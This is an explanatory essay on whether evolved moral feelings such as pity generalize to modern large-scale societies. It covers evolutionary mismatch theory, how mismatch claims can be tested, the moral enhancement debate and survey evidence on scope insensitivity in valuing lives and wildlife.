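# Whether evolved moral psychology generalizes beyond its ancestral setting

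## What is meant by an ancestral setting, a mismatch and generalization?

Moral psychology is the study of how people judge right and wrong and of the feelings, such as pity, guilt and outrage, that accompany those judgments. Evolutionary psychologists hold that natural selection shaped many of these feelings while humans lived as hunter-gatherers, in small groups and mostly among people they knew. Most people today live among strangers, and a voter, a shopper or a donor can affect millions of others whom they will never meet, some of them not yet born. *Generalization*, in this context, is the way a disposition that took shape over one range of cases behaves in cases outside that range. Whether moral feelings generalize well from small societies to large anonymous ones is partly a matter for experiment and history, and partly a matter of what "well" means. (Researchers now ask something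 similar about AI systems, which acquire values in training and then act on them elsewhere.)

### Motives and the reasons they evolved

Suppose that mothers in some ancestral population differ in how strongly an infant's crying moves them, and that part of the difference is hereditary. Infants of the more responsive mothers survive more often and inherit the disposition. After enough generations, nearly every mother has it. She wants the crying to stop and the child to be warm and safe. No mother at any stage needs to want descendants, or to know that her infant carries her genes, for this to happen.

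Cosmides, Andres Guzman and Tooby (2019), in *The Evolution of Moral Cognition*, argue, roughly, that people are wrong to say mothers love their children out of a selfish desire to spread their genes, because mothers have no such intention. Biologists distinguish two kinds of explanation. A *proximate* explanation describes the mechanism at work now and the information it responds to, such as a baby's cry and the distress it causes. An *ultimate* explanation describes the selection pressures that made this mechanism spread at the expense of its alternatives. Both can be true of the same act, and the ultimate explanation does not show that the love is a disguise for something else.

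According to Cosmides and colleagues, selection did not simply produce the desire to reproduce as much as possible, because no general-purpose mind could work out which of today's actions will lead to the most surviving offspring decades later. They propose that the mind is instead a collection of specialized systems, each of which responds to cues that used to be present when its response was useful. Some cues are concrete, such as a hungry infant's cry, which starts the flow of milk in a nursing mother. Others are more abstract, such as whether hunting success depends mostly on luck or on effort. Sharing food widely is much more useful when success is mostly luck, so they expect people's sense of a fair share to depend on why they think a neighbor lacks food.

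In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) had earlier warned against mistaking the "goal" of evolution for the goal of an organism. One of their examples is that humans appear to lose sexual interest in people with whom they spent their first years in close contact. Among hunter-gatherers those people were usually siblings, so the mechanism reduced inbreeding. In Israeli kibbutzim, or communal settlements, unrelated children were raised together in small groups from infancy, and they too grew up with little sexual interest in one another. A theorist who thinks that people strive for fitness would have to look for some hidden reproductive advantage in this avoidance. Tooby and Cosmides can explain it without one, because the mechanism responds to early close contact whether or not the children are related.

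### The ancestral setting and its variety

The *ancestral setting* of a trait is the range of past social and physical conditions under which natural selection shaped it. The usual technical term is the "environment of evolutionary adaptedness". Tooby and Cosmides define it as a statistical composite of the features of past environments that bore on the trait, weighted by how often they occurred and how much they affected reproduction. It is therefore not a single place and time, as the term suggests, and it differs from trait to trait. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *Environments of evolutionary adaptedness (EEA)* contrasts color vision, whose setting is the light on land over hundreds of millions of years, with fathers' care for their young, whose setting goes back perhaps two million. For moral feelings, the features that matter are mostly social, such as how many people a person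 met, how well they knew them, and whom they could help or hurt.

In the standard reconstruction, people lived in mobile bands of a few dozen, shared food and tolerated little hierarchy. But they also had contact with other bands. In *Hunter-Gatherer Inter-Band Interaction Rates*, Hill, Wood and colleagues (2014) asked Ache foragers in Paraguay and Hadza foragers in Tanzania about their dealings with randomly chosen adults of the same sex from across the tribe, 1,201 pairs in all. They estimated that a person deals with more than three hundred same-sex adults over a lifetime, whereas a male chimpanzee interacts with about twenty other males. Including children and the other sex brings a person's social world to about a thousand people. Care also extended beyond relatives. *Hunter–Gatherer children's close-proximity networks* reports that among the Agta of the Philippines and the BaYaka of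 the Congo Basin, unrelated campmates and siblings were the two groups most involved with young children.

Some anthropologists still think the standard reconstruction is too narrow. Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, note that in 1964 nine camps of the !Kung, a southern African people whom scholars often treat as typical foragers, had from 9 to 117 residents. Some foragers who lived off rich fisheries had villages of more than a thousand. The Calusa of Florida, who barely farmed, had a hereditary ruler, tribute and full-time soldiers. Such places may have been rare but still held many people. Singh and Glowacki imagine 500 equal patches of land, 499 as thinly settled as !Kung country and one as dense as the most crowded forager districts of New Guinea. About a quarter of the total population would live in the dense patch.

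Boyd and Richerson, in *Large-scale cooperation in small-scale foraging societies* (2022), make the related case that mobile foragers cooperated in large groups. Hunters in Colorado drove some 200 bison into a ravine 8,500 years ago, and the quantity of meat suggests that about 150 people took part. In 1771, an observer saw 350 to 600 people at a single caribou drive in the Arctic.

The evidence for a range of ancestral societies has limits. Boyd and Richerson looked specifically for cases of large-scale cooperation and acknowledge that their cases are not a random sample. Singh and Glowacki concede that the African record before 12,000 years ago lacks conclusive finds of large settled societies. They infer such societies from ancient shell heaps and from how recent foragers live in rich habitats, and they add that rising seas have probably covered the best sites. It still seems safer to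 assume a range of societies than one typical band, so the claim that our ancestors had no practice in cooperating with near-strangers is open to real doubt. Singh and Glowacki suggest that life in villages of a thousand could have favored a readiness to side with unfamiliar people who carried the marks of one's own group. Whether ancestral societies were varied or all much alike, nobody in them could feed, cure or injure a person on another continent, as people can now.

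### Mismatch

An *evolutionary mismatch* occurs when a changed environment makes a trait worse at what selection favored it for. The standard example is the taste for sugar. *The evolutionary mismatch hypothesis* (Li, Van Vugt and Colarelli, 2018) describes this taste as a rule with an input and an output. The rule is to eat the sweetest thing available. When the sweetest things were fruit, yams and honey, the rule provided energy and useful nutrients. Now that they are soda and candy, the same rule provides too many calories and few nutrients, and raises the risk of diabetes.

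*Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* (Lloyd, Rao and colleagues, 2024) describes an unusually clear case of mismatch. Some insects breed in ponds, which they find by the polarized light that water reflects. Solar panels polarize light even more strongly than water does, so the insects prefer the panels, lay their eggs there and leave no descendants. Once researchers had identified this cue, they could interfere with it by adding white borders to the panels, which made them 10 to 26 times less attractive to the insects.

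In the kibbutz and solar panel examples, the cue is present without the thing it used to signal. The thing can also be present without the cue, as when children cry in a famine on another continent, where a potential helper can't hear them. Many suspected failures of moral feeling take this second form, in which people need help but the cue is missing.

Researchers use the word "mismatch" in different ways. Lloyd and colleagues reserve it for harmful effects, while Li and colleagues allow that a mismatch can be good for people or even for their fitness. Boyd and Richerson use "mismatch hypothesis" for the more specific idea that modern people cooperate with strangers only because a small-group psychology misfires in large groups, and they reject that idea. Some theorists have used mismatch to explain why people are kinder to strangers than expected, and others use it to explain why people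 are not kinder. The concept is so flexible that it can account for almost anything unless researchers specify the trait, the cue and the change in the environment, and then test the claim.

### Three questions about generalization

A trait can only work "worse" by some standard. Lloyd and colleagues usually mean reproductive fitness, but they also count welfare, since a disease that strikes late in life may hardly affect fitness and still be well worth curing. Li and colleagues explicitly separate effects on fitness from effects on people's well-being or values. For moral dispositions, it helps to separate three questions.

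- **Fitness:** does the disposition still promote its holder's survival and reproduction?
- **Moral aims:** does it still serve aims that its holder endorses on reflection, such as reducing suffering?
- **Scope:** does concern now extend to beings it did not at first cover? (Philosophers call the set of beings whose interests count the *moral circle*, and its growth or shrinkage over history is a separate factual matter.)

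Contraception shows how the first two can differ. Sexual desire evolved because sex led to children. Birth control breaks that link, so desire now works badly by the fitness standard, but nothing has gone wrong for a couple who want each other and do not want a baby. Li and colleagues list birth control as a mismatch that lowers fitness and benefits the people concerned. They contrast it with a boss who promotes a nephew over better candidates, which may raise the boss's fitness but is bad by the standards of most modern workplaces. Contraception does not involve scope, because it does not make any new being an object of concern.

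Suppose a person sees a photograph of a sick child in a distant country and pays for the child's treatment. The child is not a relative and will never repay the favor. The donor gains no reproductive benefit, except perhaps through a better reputation among neighbors, and in that respect pity resembles the insect's attraction to the panel. But the donor wanted the child to get well, and if the treatment works, the donor has achieved that aim and helped someone far beyond the reach of a forager. Calling this a misfire describes its evolutionary history but gives the donor no reason to regret the gift.

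Wider concern can still fail the moral standard, for example if the same donor sends money to a project that does the child no good. Edge's *Evolutionary Psychology*, a short statement on a website of scientific essays, raises the same worry about politics, where laws that satisfy our moral intuitions may regularly fail to produce the results we want. The moral standard also depends on what the holder endorses, so someone who believes, after careful thought, that they owe foreigners nothing does not fail it by ignoring a foreign famine. Critics who think this belief is wrong need a moral argument, which evolutionary history will not supply.

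### A rule that depends on sight

The three questions can come apart within a single rule. Take "help whoever you see suffering", with numbers invented for the purpose.

Over a year, 40 people within a day's walk of a band member fall hungry, sick or injured. She can't help anyone farther away. She sees 36 of the 40, because she camps with or visits most of them, so the rule directs her to 90 percent of the people she could help.

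A modern donor can pay for food or medicine by telephone, and charities could use her money to help any of 100 million people. During the year she meets 20 people in distress and sees another 980 in news reports and appeals. The rule therefore directs her to 1,000 of the 100 million, or one in 100,000. She is as kind as the band member and can see just as well, but the number of people she can help has grown far faster than the number she sees.

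Low coverage alone is not a moral failure, since no donor can help 100 million people. The problem is which people the rule selects. Suppose she has $1,000 to give, and helping one of the people she sees costs $100, while $10 would help many of those she never sees just as much. If she follows the rule, she helps 10 people when she could have helped 100. If, on reflection, she wants to relieve as much suffering as she can, following the rule loses nine-tenths of the good she could have done. If she thinks she owes something special to the people in front of her, the loss is smaller, and there may be none.

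The answer is different for fitness. The rule often benefited the band member because the people she saw were relatives, sharing partners and others likely to return the help, whereas the donor can expect little back from anyone on either list. The rule has done rather well on scope, since pictures have extended to foreigners a response that once covered only the neighborhood, although it still leaves out nearly everyone the donor could help.

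### Culture also evolves

Culture also shapes moral feeling and how it operates in a changed world. Customs, beliefs and institutions vary, spread and die out much faster than genes. Wilson, in *Evolutionary Mismatch and What To Do About It*, notes that culture repairs genetic mismatches, as warm clothing does in cold climates, and creates new ones, such as religious teachings of dominion over the earth that persist when people need more sustainable habits. Even societies without central government use culture to extend cooperation beyond the band. Glowacki and Lew-Levy (2022), in *How small-scale societies achieve large-scale cooperation*, point to social norms, reputation, exchange relationships and institutions for sharing risk. Powers, van Schaik and Lehmann (2021), in *Cooperation in large‐scale human societies*, argue that as societies grew, people devised new rules of exchange and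 collective action under which self-interested individuals would still help others. Culture may also have influenced genetic evolution. Singh and Glowacki reason that if people repeatedly built large societies over many thousands of years, those societies would have been part of the environment in which selection acted. A present-day donor's pity therefore has a cultural history as well as a genetic one, and the charity that shows her a photograph of a distant child is an institution that supplies the missing cue.

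## How can one show that a moral intuition is mismatched?

A donor who pays to treat one photographed child, but gives nothing to a famine she has only read about, may have an evolved response to visible distress. Or she may have learned from her family and from advertising that charity works this way, or she may find it hard to think about large numbers of anything. Each of these explanations would predict the same donation, so a theorist who calls her response a mismatch needs evidence for the evolutionary one.

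The claim that a moral intuition is mismatched has five parts:

1. The intuition exists in a form that researchers can define, and it is widespread.
2. Natural selection favored it because of some particular effect, which is its function.
3. The environment has changed in a way that bears on that effect.
4. The intuition now produces the effect less well than it used to.
5. Learning, culture or general limits of thought do not explain the pattern equally well.

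Lloyd and colleagues give a longer list that also includes which population evolved the trait, how parents pass it on, and how it does harm now. They treat confirmation as a matter of degree, so a hypothesis with evidence for only some of these points is incomplete but still has value.

### Function and failure

The philosopher Karen Neander calls the effects that explain why a trait spread its *selected effects*. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but only pumping is a selected effect, because hearts spread by pumping blood. *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* (Cofnas, 2016) uses her idea to define mismatch as a change in the environment that stops a trait from producing its selected effects, or makes it worse at producing them.

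A trait can be mismatched under this definition without causing harm. Mice probably have mechanisms for escaping from cats. Where there are no cats, those mechanisms can't serve their function, but the mice are better off. Lloyd and colleagues count only harmful cases, but unlike Cofnas, they allow that the trait may have been useless in its ancestral setting. For example, birds on remote islands often have no fear of mammals. This fearlessness may have had no function, but it became disastrous when predators arrived.

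Cofnas distinguishes four ways in which a trait can fail:

- It does not develop properly. Thalidomide, a drug that pregnant women once took, stopped their children's limbs from forming.
- It develops but no longer works. Pale peppered moths were hard to see on lichen-covered trees until factory smoke killed the lichen and exposed the dark bark.
- The organism misreads its surroundings. In the reverse of the kibbutz case, siblings who grew up apart often feel no sexual aversion when they meet as adults, even though they know that they are related.
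- The organism's responses no longer fit together, or occur too often or too seldom. An apartment cat stalks shadows, pounces on string and eats from a dish.

Most suspected failures of moral feeling would be misreadings. Cofnas's example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by cheating, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both cheat. About half of subjects cooperate even when they play anonymously and only once. The psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa proposed that nobody in the ancestral setting dealt with others anonymously or could be sure of never meeting them again, so the mechanisms that govern exchange do not adjust for either condition.

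That explanation is possible, but the game does not establish it. Subjects may instead be following a habit from ordinary life, where cooperating usually benefits them. Kanazawa's proposal is at least testable. If the mechanism cannot register anonymity, stronger assurances that nobody will learn a player's choice should make little difference to how often people cooperate.

### Where the evidence could come from

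Cross-cultural samples help test whether an intuition is widespread, which is an important check because most psychological research has used Western subjects. They are much weaker evidence of where the intuition came from. Garvey (2018), in *The evolution of morality and its rollback*, points out that if many unconnected societies forbid murder, the reason may be that people in each one realized that forbidding it was a good idea. An intuition found everywhere is better evidence of evolution when it is not an obviously sensible response to problems that all societies share.

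Studies of children can show whether a response appears before anyone could have taught it. This evidence is not decisive, because children learn their first language early and some biological traits, such as beards, appear late. In *How to Test an Evolutionary Hypothesis about Disease*, Nesse (2022) asks more generally whether selection shaped a trait at all, or whether the trait is something like speaking French.

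To check a trait's proposed function, researchers can test whether people in small-scale societies who have more of the trait survive and reproduce more successfully. Lloyd and colleagues call such comparisons "natural experiments" and urge caution because living foragers are not ancestral ones. Comparing people with different levels of exposure to the new condition can then show whether that condition causes the harm.

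The famine that German forces imposed on the Netherlands toward the end of the Second World War shows why rival explanations need attention. It lasted seven months, and decades later, people who had been in the womb at the time had more diet-related disease than those born earlier or later. Hunger may simply have disrupted their development. Or scarce food before birth may have set their metabolism for a lifetime of scarcity, which would have been useful in a past where early scarcity tended to last, but they then grew up amid plenty. Only the second explanation describes a mismatch. If hunger disrupted development, it should do damage whatever a person later eats, whereas a mismatch should mostly harm those who later eat well. Lloyd and colleagues report that later research has favored the mismatch explanation.

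### The checklist applied to sugar

The taste for sugar does well on most of the listed criteria. Newborns like sweet things before anyone teaches them to, and the liking is so general that, as Lloyd and colleagues remark, no one can produce a human without it for an experiment. Its function is easy to infer because ripe fruit and honey are sweet and contain energy in any forest, whatever the size or customs of the band. The change in diet is also easy to measure, in grams of refined sugar per person. Culture affects how much candy people buy, but it does not explain why newborns like sweetness, and ignorance does not explain why people who know that soda is bad for them still want it.

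Soda does supply energy, so it is a little less clear than the usual account implies that the taste for sugar now does its job worse. Much of the disease that sugar causes comes late in life, so the case for a mismatch rests partly on welfare. Lloyd and colleagues cite a natural experiment from the Trobriand Islands of Melanesia, where people ate a largely pre-agricultural diet. The Westerners with the fewest fatty deposits in their blood vessels had about as many as the islanders with the most. This is strong evidence about a whole diet, but separating the effect of sugar from everything else takes controlled trials.

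Cofnas counts artificially sweetened food as a mismatch too, because it tastes sweet without providing the energy that sweetness used to signal. Judged by function, diet soda is a more complete failure than ordinary soda, but someone trying to avoid diabetes may still be wise to drink it.

### The checklist applied to pity

The donor's weak response to a famine reported without pictures is harder to assess, partly because it is unclear what the trait is. Unlike pity for a crying child, a lack of feeling about people one has only read about may not be a trait. Foragers had no written reports, so selection could neither favor nor remove a response to them. On Cofnas's account, the change in environment then has no selected effect to disrupt. Lloyd and colleagues could still call the weak response a mismatch, because they accept traits that once had no function.

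The function of pity is also less certain than that of a sweet tooth. Pity may have spread because it protected children, because it brought help in return, or because it improved people's reputations. We would expect pity to fail in different situations depending on which explanation is right, and we have no evidence from the past that is as informative about pity as honey is about the sweet tooth. The environment has clearly changed, since people now have television and bank transfers.

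But it is doubtful that pity now serves its evolved function less well. The donor still responds when her own child cries, and ignoring distant strangers does not reduce her fitness. Her neglect of the famine is a failure only by a moral standard, and it harms other people, whereas the diabetes that comes from drinking soda harms the drinker.

The rival explanations are stronger here as well. If she is equally vague about large sums of money or large distances, there may be nothing specifically moral to explain.

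### "Unfit for the future"

The philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson (2012) use mismatch in *Unfit for the future* to argue that humanity should look for biomedical ways to improve its moral motivation. They begin with the claim that for most of the past 150,000 years people lived in groups no larger than about 150. Injuring someone in such a group was much easier than curing them, so a morality that forbade harm and demanded little help protected people well enough. People also cared mostly about the near future and about family and friends, and they felt less responsible for an outcome when many others had helped to cause it. These dispositions were tolerable while a person's tools could affect only a few acres, but people now have nuclear weapons and are changing the climate.

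Savulescu and Persson do not expect democracy to make up for this. A well-known theorem states that if each voter is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the majority in a large electorate is almost certain to be right. They argue that the reverse holds if evolved biases make each voter slightly more likely to be wrong. If 10,001 independent voters each have a 49 percent chance of choosing the better policy, the majority chooses it only about 2 percent of the time. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the assumption that the biases push voters below 50 percent, and the theorem is not evidence for that.

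Persson and Savulescu conclude, fairly cautiously, that because moral education has had only modest success over a couple of millennia, researchers should also study drugs, genetic changes and other direct ways of changing motivation. In a later reply to critics, *Moral hard-wiring and moral enhancement*, they grant that social reform may matter more and that no treatment now in sight would make people less partial to their friends and family.

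That reply also contains their best case that some moral dispositions are "hard-wired", by which they mean genetically based and present in normal social conditions. They compare these dispositions to the fear of spiders, which persists in places where spiders have been harmless for hundreds of generations, even among people who know the spiders are harmless. They also note that only a few rich democracies have met the United Nations' decades-old target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in aid, even though the official morality of such countries holds that all humans have equal worth.

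The aid figures show a gap between what people profess and what they do, but that gap could have many causes. Persson and Savulescu offer the evolutionary cause as a hypothesis. They also acknowledge that the bias toward the near future affects purely selfish choices too, which makes it look more like a general feature of decision-making than a moral mechanism formed in small groups.

### Does the evolutionary story add anything?

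Segovia-Cuéllar and Del Savio (2021), in *On the use of evolutionary mismatch theories in debating human prosociality*, think that arguments like Persson and Savulescu's are moral theories presented in evolutionary terms. Persson and Savulescu identify the faults in human psychology by looking at terrorism, climate change and global poverty, and their list of faults would be the same without the passages about the Pleistocene.

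Human psychology is also so flexible that theorists can nearly always find an ancient disposition to blame for whatever they already dislike. The economist Friedrich Hayek regarded the demand for a just distribution of wealth as a primitive instinct that endangers modern markets, whereas Persson and Savulescu complain that people in rich countries care too little about the distribution of wealth. *Evolutionary Mismatch* also counts the mistreatment of women and the lack of retirement planning as mismatches. According to CASTAC's *Modern Lives and Stone Age Minds* (2018), popular writers have applied the idea to a vast number of modern social problems. It is hard to think of fossil evidence that would change any of these people's minds about what is wrong with the world.

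Segovia-Cuéllar and Del Savio also doubt that ancestral groups fought one another as constantly as the argument supposes, and they reject the inference that evolved dispositions must be slow to change. Children's dispositions develop among particular norms and institutions, so a change in the institutions can change the dispositions within a generation. Culture, by contrast, can change slowly. Lloyd and colleagues cite the political scientist Robert Putnam's work on Italy, which gave its regions more power in the 1970s. The northern regions governed themselves better than the southern ones, and Putnam traced the difference to forms of social organization about a thousand years old. Genes can also change faster than people assume. After dairy farming began, populations in Europe and Africa separately evolved the ability to digest milk as adults. The age of a disposition is therefore a poor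 guide to how hard it is to change.

This criticism seems right about the diagnosis of mismatch. It is less damaging to evolutionary explanations, and Segovia-Cuéllar and Del Savio themselves allow that moral concerns are as good a starting point as any for empirical research.

### Moral work done by institutions

Garvey raises a different doubt. Even if selection equipped ancestral humans with mechanisms for detecting and punishing cheats, people may no longer have those mechanisms in full, because courts and police now do much of this for them.

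In one experiment, capuchin monkeys that had been content to trade a token for a piece of cucumber often refused it, and sometimes threw it away, once they saw others get a grape for the same token. A monkey has only its own agitation to protect it against unequal treatment, but a person who has been robbed can call the police, and the state will prosecute some crimes even if the victim feels nothing and makes no complaint. Garvey adds that people readily hand over mental work when they can. When subjects in another study knew which computer folder held a piece of information, they remembered the folder better and the information worse.

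Organs that stop being useful often shrink or disappear, as the eyes of cave fish have. Garvey calls this *rollback* and argues that it can be quick, because breaking a complicated mechanism is much easier than building one. It may not require genetic change, if children who grow up with legal institutions develop differently. If so, a theorist who finds a modern intuition working badly cannot assume that it is the ancestral intuition operating in a new environment.

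Garvey presents this as a conjecture, and there is little direct evidence for it. Laws reduce the need for private revenge, but it is doubtful that indignation has withered away, since drivers still get angry when they lose a parking space. To show that moral attitudes are mostly momentary products of a situation, Garvey cites the Stanford Prison Experiment and studies in which bad smells made moral judgments harsher. Neither has held up well. Critics have found that the experimenters coached the prison guards, and larger studies of disgust have found little or no effect on moral judgment. Persson and Savulescu also object to leaving morality to institutions, because in a democracy voters must first elect politicians who propose those institutions.

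The conjecture is still useful as a warning that an unaided person's feelings about cheating may be a poor guide to how a society deals with cheats.

### What defenders can reply

Critics often dismiss mismatch hypotheses as "just-so stories". Lloyd and colleagues reply that a just-so story is only an untested hypothesis, as every hypothesis is at first. Defenders can also concede that they rely on moral judgment to decide what counts as a problem. Similarly, it was worth asking where the taste for sugar came from even though doctors had already decided that diabetes was bad.

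One can argue that a moral intuition resists change by citing the historical record instead of the intuition's evolutionary age. Persson and Savulescu note that utopian thinkers since Plato have wanted parents to be impartial between their own children and other people's, and that neither argument nor social pressure is likely to make parents impartial. That is a reason to expect partiality to last, whether its roots are genetic or cultural.

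Their most interesting reply is that a trait's origins can help predict where else it will fail. Newly hatched sea turtles find the sea by moving toward the light that water reflects. Anyone who knows this can predict that lamps in beach houses will draw them inland, as they do, and can suggest shielding the lamps. Suppose, similarly, that pity evolved as a response to faces and cries. It should then be weak toward fish, which make no sound people can hear when they suffer, and toward people whom a policy will injure ten years from now. It should also respond to things that cannot suffer, such as teddy bears, which are among Cofnas's examples of misleading cues. Someone who merely believes that people give too little to the poor would have no reason to expect pity for a teddy bear.

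The rival explanations also suggest different remedies. If the problem is a missing cue, a photograph should raise more money than a better table of figures. If people struggle to grasp large numbers, the table may work better. Evolutionary reasoning can suggest which cue to test, but experiments are needed to show whether people respond to it. A charity can then use the results to design its appeal without taking a view on how the response evolved.

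## Does help keep pace with the number of people in need?

The best-known evidence that people struggle to value large numbers comes from a survey of 1,205 shoppers at two malls near Atlanta. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reports what they would pay to keep migrating waterfowl from dying in ponds of waste oil. Each shopper read about only one program, which would cover the ponds and prevent 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 deaths a year. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median in every group was $25. (These figures exclude the 29 percent of answers that were protests, implausibly large or not numbers.) People show *scope insensitivity* when they value a benefit almost the same despite a large change in the number helped.

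Exxon paid for the survey by Desvousges and colleagues. Its tanker *Exxon Valdez* had spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil in Alaska in 1989, and the company expected a damages claim that would include the loss felt by Americans who would never visit that coast but cared what happened to it. That concern has no market price, so economists estimate its value by *contingent valuation*, which means asking people in a survey what they would pay. *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) describes a large national survey of this kind about the spill. Exxon stood to gain from evidence that the method is unreliable, and Desvousges and colleagues concluded that it is. They say that the company did not steer their work, and Desvousges later recalled that he had expected the survey to pass "such a simple test".

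### How flat is the curve?

Suppose that the value people place on saving N birds is V = k × N^a, where k is a constant and the exponent a measures how strongly value responds to number. If a is 1, ten times as many birds are worth ten times as much. If a is 0, the number makes no difference. Dividing the value of the largest program by that of the smallest removes k, and taking logarithms gives

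a = ln(88/80) / ln(200,000/2,000) = 0.095 / 4.605 ≈ 0.02.

At that rate, doubling the number of birds adds about 1.4 percent to their value. If value were proportional to the number of birds, $80 for 2,000 birds would have become $8,000 for 200,000.

Two end points are not enough to establish that the curve has this shape, and the middle group offered slightly less than the first. A few very large answers can also change an average a lot, and Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, finds several in the bird data. He worked on the national survey about the Alaskan spill, so he too had a side in the dispute. He also thinks that people filling in a form at a mall give it little attention. The form described the three programs as saving "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, so someone who looked at the percentages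 would have seen little difference between the first two.

Two other researchers, Schkade and Payne, had given the same questionnaire to 87 people who talked through their reasoning as they answered. Carson reanalyzed their data with and without the largest answers. The table shows the end-point calculation for his figures and for the original survey's.

| Data | 2,000 birds | 20,000 birds | 200,000 birds | Exponent |
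|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mall survey, averages | $80 | $78 | $88 | 0.02 |
| Mall survey, medians | $25 | $25 | $25 | 0 |
| Mall survey, averages from a logarithmic model | $81 | $80 | $123 | 0.09 |
| Thinking aloud, averages | $84 | $62 | $122 | 0.08 |
| Thinking aloud, two largest answers removed | $54 | $62 | $88 | 0.11 |
| Thinking aloud, medians | $25 | $30 | $50 | 0.15 |
| Strictly proportional value | $80 | $800 | $8,000 | 1 |

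Removing just two answers from the thinking-aloud data puts the three programs in the expected order, which suggests that those people were not ignoring the numbers altogether. But Carson concedes that the mall survey is probably evidence of insensitivity for anyone willing to trust a quick survey of that kind. Even the most favorable row has an exponent of 0.15, which means that people respond to the number of birds only very weakly.

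### Why the answers barely rise

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) suggested that people picture one exhausted bird soaked in oil, whether they hear that 2,000 or 200,000 birds are drowning. In this account, their feeling about that picture determines how much they would pay to save the birds, so the amount is much the same for both numbers.

Other explanations are more ordinary. A shopper with $100 to spare cannot offer $8,000, however much she cares. She may be paying for the *warm glow* of having contributed, which does not depend on what the contribution achieves. Or she may doubt that anyone could save 200,000 birds. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, collect thirteen explanations from the literature and test several with a survey of 1,400 Norwegians. Each respondent read about an oil spill of one of four sizes near the Lofoten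 islands and said whether their household would pay a given extra annual tax to prevent it. The estimated value of prevention rose from 1,086 kroner for a small spill to 1,869 for a very large one.

They express this as a *scope elasticity*, the percentage rise in value for each 1 percent rise in the size of the benefit. An elasticity of 1 would again mean proportional value. Comparing the smallest spill with the largest, they got 0.27. (Their formula measures changes against midpoints, and it would give about 0.05 for the bird survey.) They then checked how far the figure moved when they allowed for each explanation:

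- Allowing for income brought it down slightly, to 0.23, so tight budgets do not seem to be the main cause.
- Allowing for people whose stated reasons suggested a warm glow raised it to 0.38.
- Allowing for how likely people thought each spill was raised it to 0.41, the largest change.

People's doubts about whether a plan will happen therefore affect how much they value it. In Carson's example, people in Kentucky valued a plan to preserve all of the state's horse farms less than a plan to preserve three-quarters of them, probably because they did not think the complete plan would happen. Limited budgets also seem a weak explanation for the bird results, since half of the shoppers offered $25 or less and many of them could presumably have paid another $10.

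None of the adjustments brought the Norwegian figure near 1. The estimates also depend heavily on how average values are calculated. Another standard method, applied to the same answers, gave an elasticity of only 0.08.

A value below 1 is not always a mistake. Lopes and Kipperberg cite a survey in which people would pay $0.72 per hectare for the first five hectares of giant panda habitat, but almost nothing for each extra hectare by the time the total reached 200. If they wanted pandas to survive, more land may have added little. Someone who minds each bird's suffering has a reason to pay more to save more birds, because the last bird to land in the oil suffers as much as the first. By the moral standard, then, a flat curve is a failure for someone who cares about each animal's suffering, but may be quite reasonable for someone who wants a species to survive. The mall survey did not record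 which of these concerns the shoppers had.

### What changes when people can compare

Another explanation is that 20,000 birds is a hard quantity to judge when there is nothing to compare it with. The psychologist Christopher Hsee demonstrated this problem with dinnerware in *Less Is Better* (1998). One set had 24 pieces, all intact. A larger set had the same 24 pieces plus 16 more, nine of them broken, leaving 31 intact. People who saw only one set offered about $33 if it was the smaller one and $23 if it was the larger. They could easily judge that a few broken saucers were a flaw, but hardly anyone knows whether 24 pieces is a lot for a dinner set. People who saw both sets offered slightly more for the larger one. Psychologists call judging an option alone *separate evaluation* and judging options side by side *joint evaluation*.

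Joint evaluation also helps with environmental goods. Carson reports that when the same person values several levels of a benefit, they almost always value the larger levels more. Critics reply that this test is too easy, since anyone who has just offered $20 for a small program knows they ought to offer more for a bigger one. Carson responds with a survey that asked people to value three successive rises in the water level of Mono Lake in California. They valued the second rise more than the first, but the third much less than either because it would have toppled many of the lake's mineral towers, so they were evidently considering the effects of each rise.

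Chung (2025), in *Can virtual reality enhance scope sensitivity?*, had each participant value two programs, one protecting 20 percent of the Amazon rainforest and the other 50 percent. Some first explored the forest through a virtual reality headset, in a room heated to 32°C and scented like wet soil. Others watched the same material on a tablet. The elasticities were 0.59 and 0.58, so people in both groups would pay roughly 1.7 times as much for 2.5 times as much forest. The headset and scent evidently added nothing. Both figures are much higher than those for the birds, but everyone saw a film and compared two programs, so we cannot tell from this experiment which of these made the difference.

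Better surveys can find an effect of size even when separate groups value separate programs. Carson lists more than 30 such studies, some of which used long in-person interviews and careful visual aids. However, he chose them because they had found an effect, and he was an author of several. Chung cites a broader review by Burrows and colleagues (2017), in which 27 of 59 studies of goods that people value without using them failed the test for such an effect. That record is poor, but much better than the bird survey would suggest.

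The test is also easy to pass, because it requires only that a larger program get a significantly higher value. An exponent of 0.1 can satisfy that if the sample is large enough. A stricter test is whether the parts add up. The value of a four-part program should equal the value of the first part, plus the value of the second to someone who already has the first, and so on. *Shots fired at the end of a debate on contingent valuation* (2025), a blog post by a researcher who has used these methods, recounts a long argument over one such test. Desvousges and colleagues had found that the values of the parts of an environmental program added up to about three times the value of the whole. The economist John Whitehead reanalyzed their data in 2020 and concluded that the values did add up. Desvousges and colleagues replied that he had made errors, such as assuming that the sum of several medians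 is the median of the sum, and that correcting them reversed his result for every theoretically valid model he had used.

### From birds to human lives

People can be insensitive to numbers when judging the value of human lives, as they can with ducks. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic, Johnson and Friedrich asked how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. These answers imply about $1,111 per life saved in the first case and $100 in the second.

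They called this *psychophysical numbing*, by analogy with the senses. Lighting a candle makes an obvious difference in a dark room but no visible difference in sunlight. Similarly, saving one life feels like a great deal when only a few are in danger, and like very little when thousands are. But the answers about the grant might instead reflect a reasonable belief that an institute working on a disease that affects many more people should achieve more with the same money, which implies nothing about what a life is worth.

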